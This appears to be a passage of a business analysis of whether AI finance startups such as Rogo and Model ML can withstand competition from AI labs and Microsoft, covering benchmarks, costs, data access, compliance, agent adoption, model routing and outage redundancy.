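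Tests from later in 2026 support neither view completely. Without a finance product, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.6% on Hahn and colleagues' whole-deal tasks, which is well short of a finished deal but not a complete failure. Finance tools doubled GPT-5.5's score in Zhang and colleagues' research test, so a specialist can add a lot, though a lab could build or connect similar tools.

The labs also have a cost advantage. Suppose a banker uses tokens that list for $1,000 a year and cost the lab $500 to supply. Model ML has to charge more than $1,000 to have anything left for salaries, while the lab makes money on the tokens at any price above $500. Model ML can reduce this disadvantage by using open-weight models for the work they can handle.

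Stengel thinks the labs won't bother to compete. He says a company that really understands finance could reach $5 billion in revenue, which would be too little to interest Anthropic as it grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But $5 billion is 5% of $100 billion, and plenty of large companies would assign a team to that. A lab could also take much of the business just by producing good enough spreadsheets and slides within a subscription the bank already pays for.

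In July 2026 Stengel gave Axios another reason for confidence (*Rogo taps former Grammarly CTO for next growth phase*, 2026). The AI labs were buying consulting firms and sending more engineers to work with customers, which he took as proof that businesses need more than access to a model. He is probably right, but these purchases also give the labs people to do the same work as Model ML's forward deployed engineers.

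Anthropic is also becoming a sales channel. Banks have been able to get Rogo through Anthropic's Claude Marketplace since March 2026. That helps Rogo reach customers, and it may let Anthropic learn which finance products sell.

**Data links** look like a weak defence against competitors. LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange, agreed to make its company data and its records of more than 1.5 million deals available inside Rogo, but only to customers who already have a licence for LSEG's Workspace. LSEG still owns the data and can make the same arrangement with other companies. The common standard for connecting AI to data, which Model ML supports, makes each new link cheaper for everyone. Deciding which of two conflicting figures to use is harder, and a product that did this reliably would have a better defence than one with more links.

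**Compliance.** Stengel's best argument is about dull, exacting work. A system that handles inside information has to record each step so that a regulator can reconstruct it, and he doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic will ever want to run data rooms. Rogo spent about two years getting banks comfortable with sharing their data before it sold much. In 2025 it earned the ISO 42001 certificate for AI management, and in August 2026 it bought Rivanna, whose software reads tens of thousands of deal documents and tracks due diligence.

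This probably slows the labs down, but it is less of an obstacle to Microsoft, which already holds many banks' documents and controls who can open them. Its assistant, Copilot, works inside the same Office programs as Model ML's agents. For now Microsoft works with specialist companies. Rogo became a launch partner for Copilot in Excel in June 2026, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, and six months later Microsoft's fund backed Model ML. If bankers get used to making every request through Copilot, Microsoft can choose which to pass on to specialists and which to answer itself.

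Rogo and its customers built more than 2,450 custom agents in one week in July 2026. At that speed, most of them must be fairly simple, and a competitor could copy any one of them quickly. Replacing several hundred that a bank's teams use every day would be slower and more annoying, so Rogo's protection against competitors comes from the number of agents and from the teams being used to them.

Those habits take human effort to establish. At Baird, an American investment bank with about 600 Rogo users, on-site training and regular follow-up brought participation to 95%, and Rogo now completes about 10,000 tasks a week, or 17 per user. Model ML also gives clients hands-on help. Englander told OpenAI in 2025 that his team acts as consultants to new clients, helping them work out where AI is useful. This makes customers less likely to leave, but it requires staff, which is a reason to value Model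 ML less generously than an ordinary software company.

A neutral supplier can let banks switch between labs' models, whereas OpenAI has little reason to recommend Claude. In Rogo's own benchmark, a simple rule that chose the model by type of task and source of data scored 4.5 percentage points higher than the best single model. The same task could cost $1.26 with a top model or 2 cents with a suitable small one. Rogo sells this kind of routing, and the gain would be exaggerated if it chose the rule after seeing the scores on the same tasks. Independent tests of routers were much less encouraging.

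Neutrality is also easy to imitate. Many rivals claim to be neutral, as Stanciuc observed when HSBC invested, and Microsoft offers models from several labs.

Model ML's second argument for using several labs is that its service keeps running when one of them has an outage. If a lab's models are unavailable 0.5% of the time, a bank that relies on them loses access for about 44 hours a year. With two labs whose failures are unrelated, both would be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But using several labs doesn't protect against a failure of Azure.

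So far, the labs' finance products have not stopped the specialists from growing. Rogo's recurring revenue rose by more than 50% in one quarter of 2026, and Model ML grew twelvefold in a year when Anthropic was already selling to banks. But Rogo sells multiyear contracts, and many of its customers signed in 2025 or 2026, so they have not yet had to choose between renewing and switching to a lab's product.
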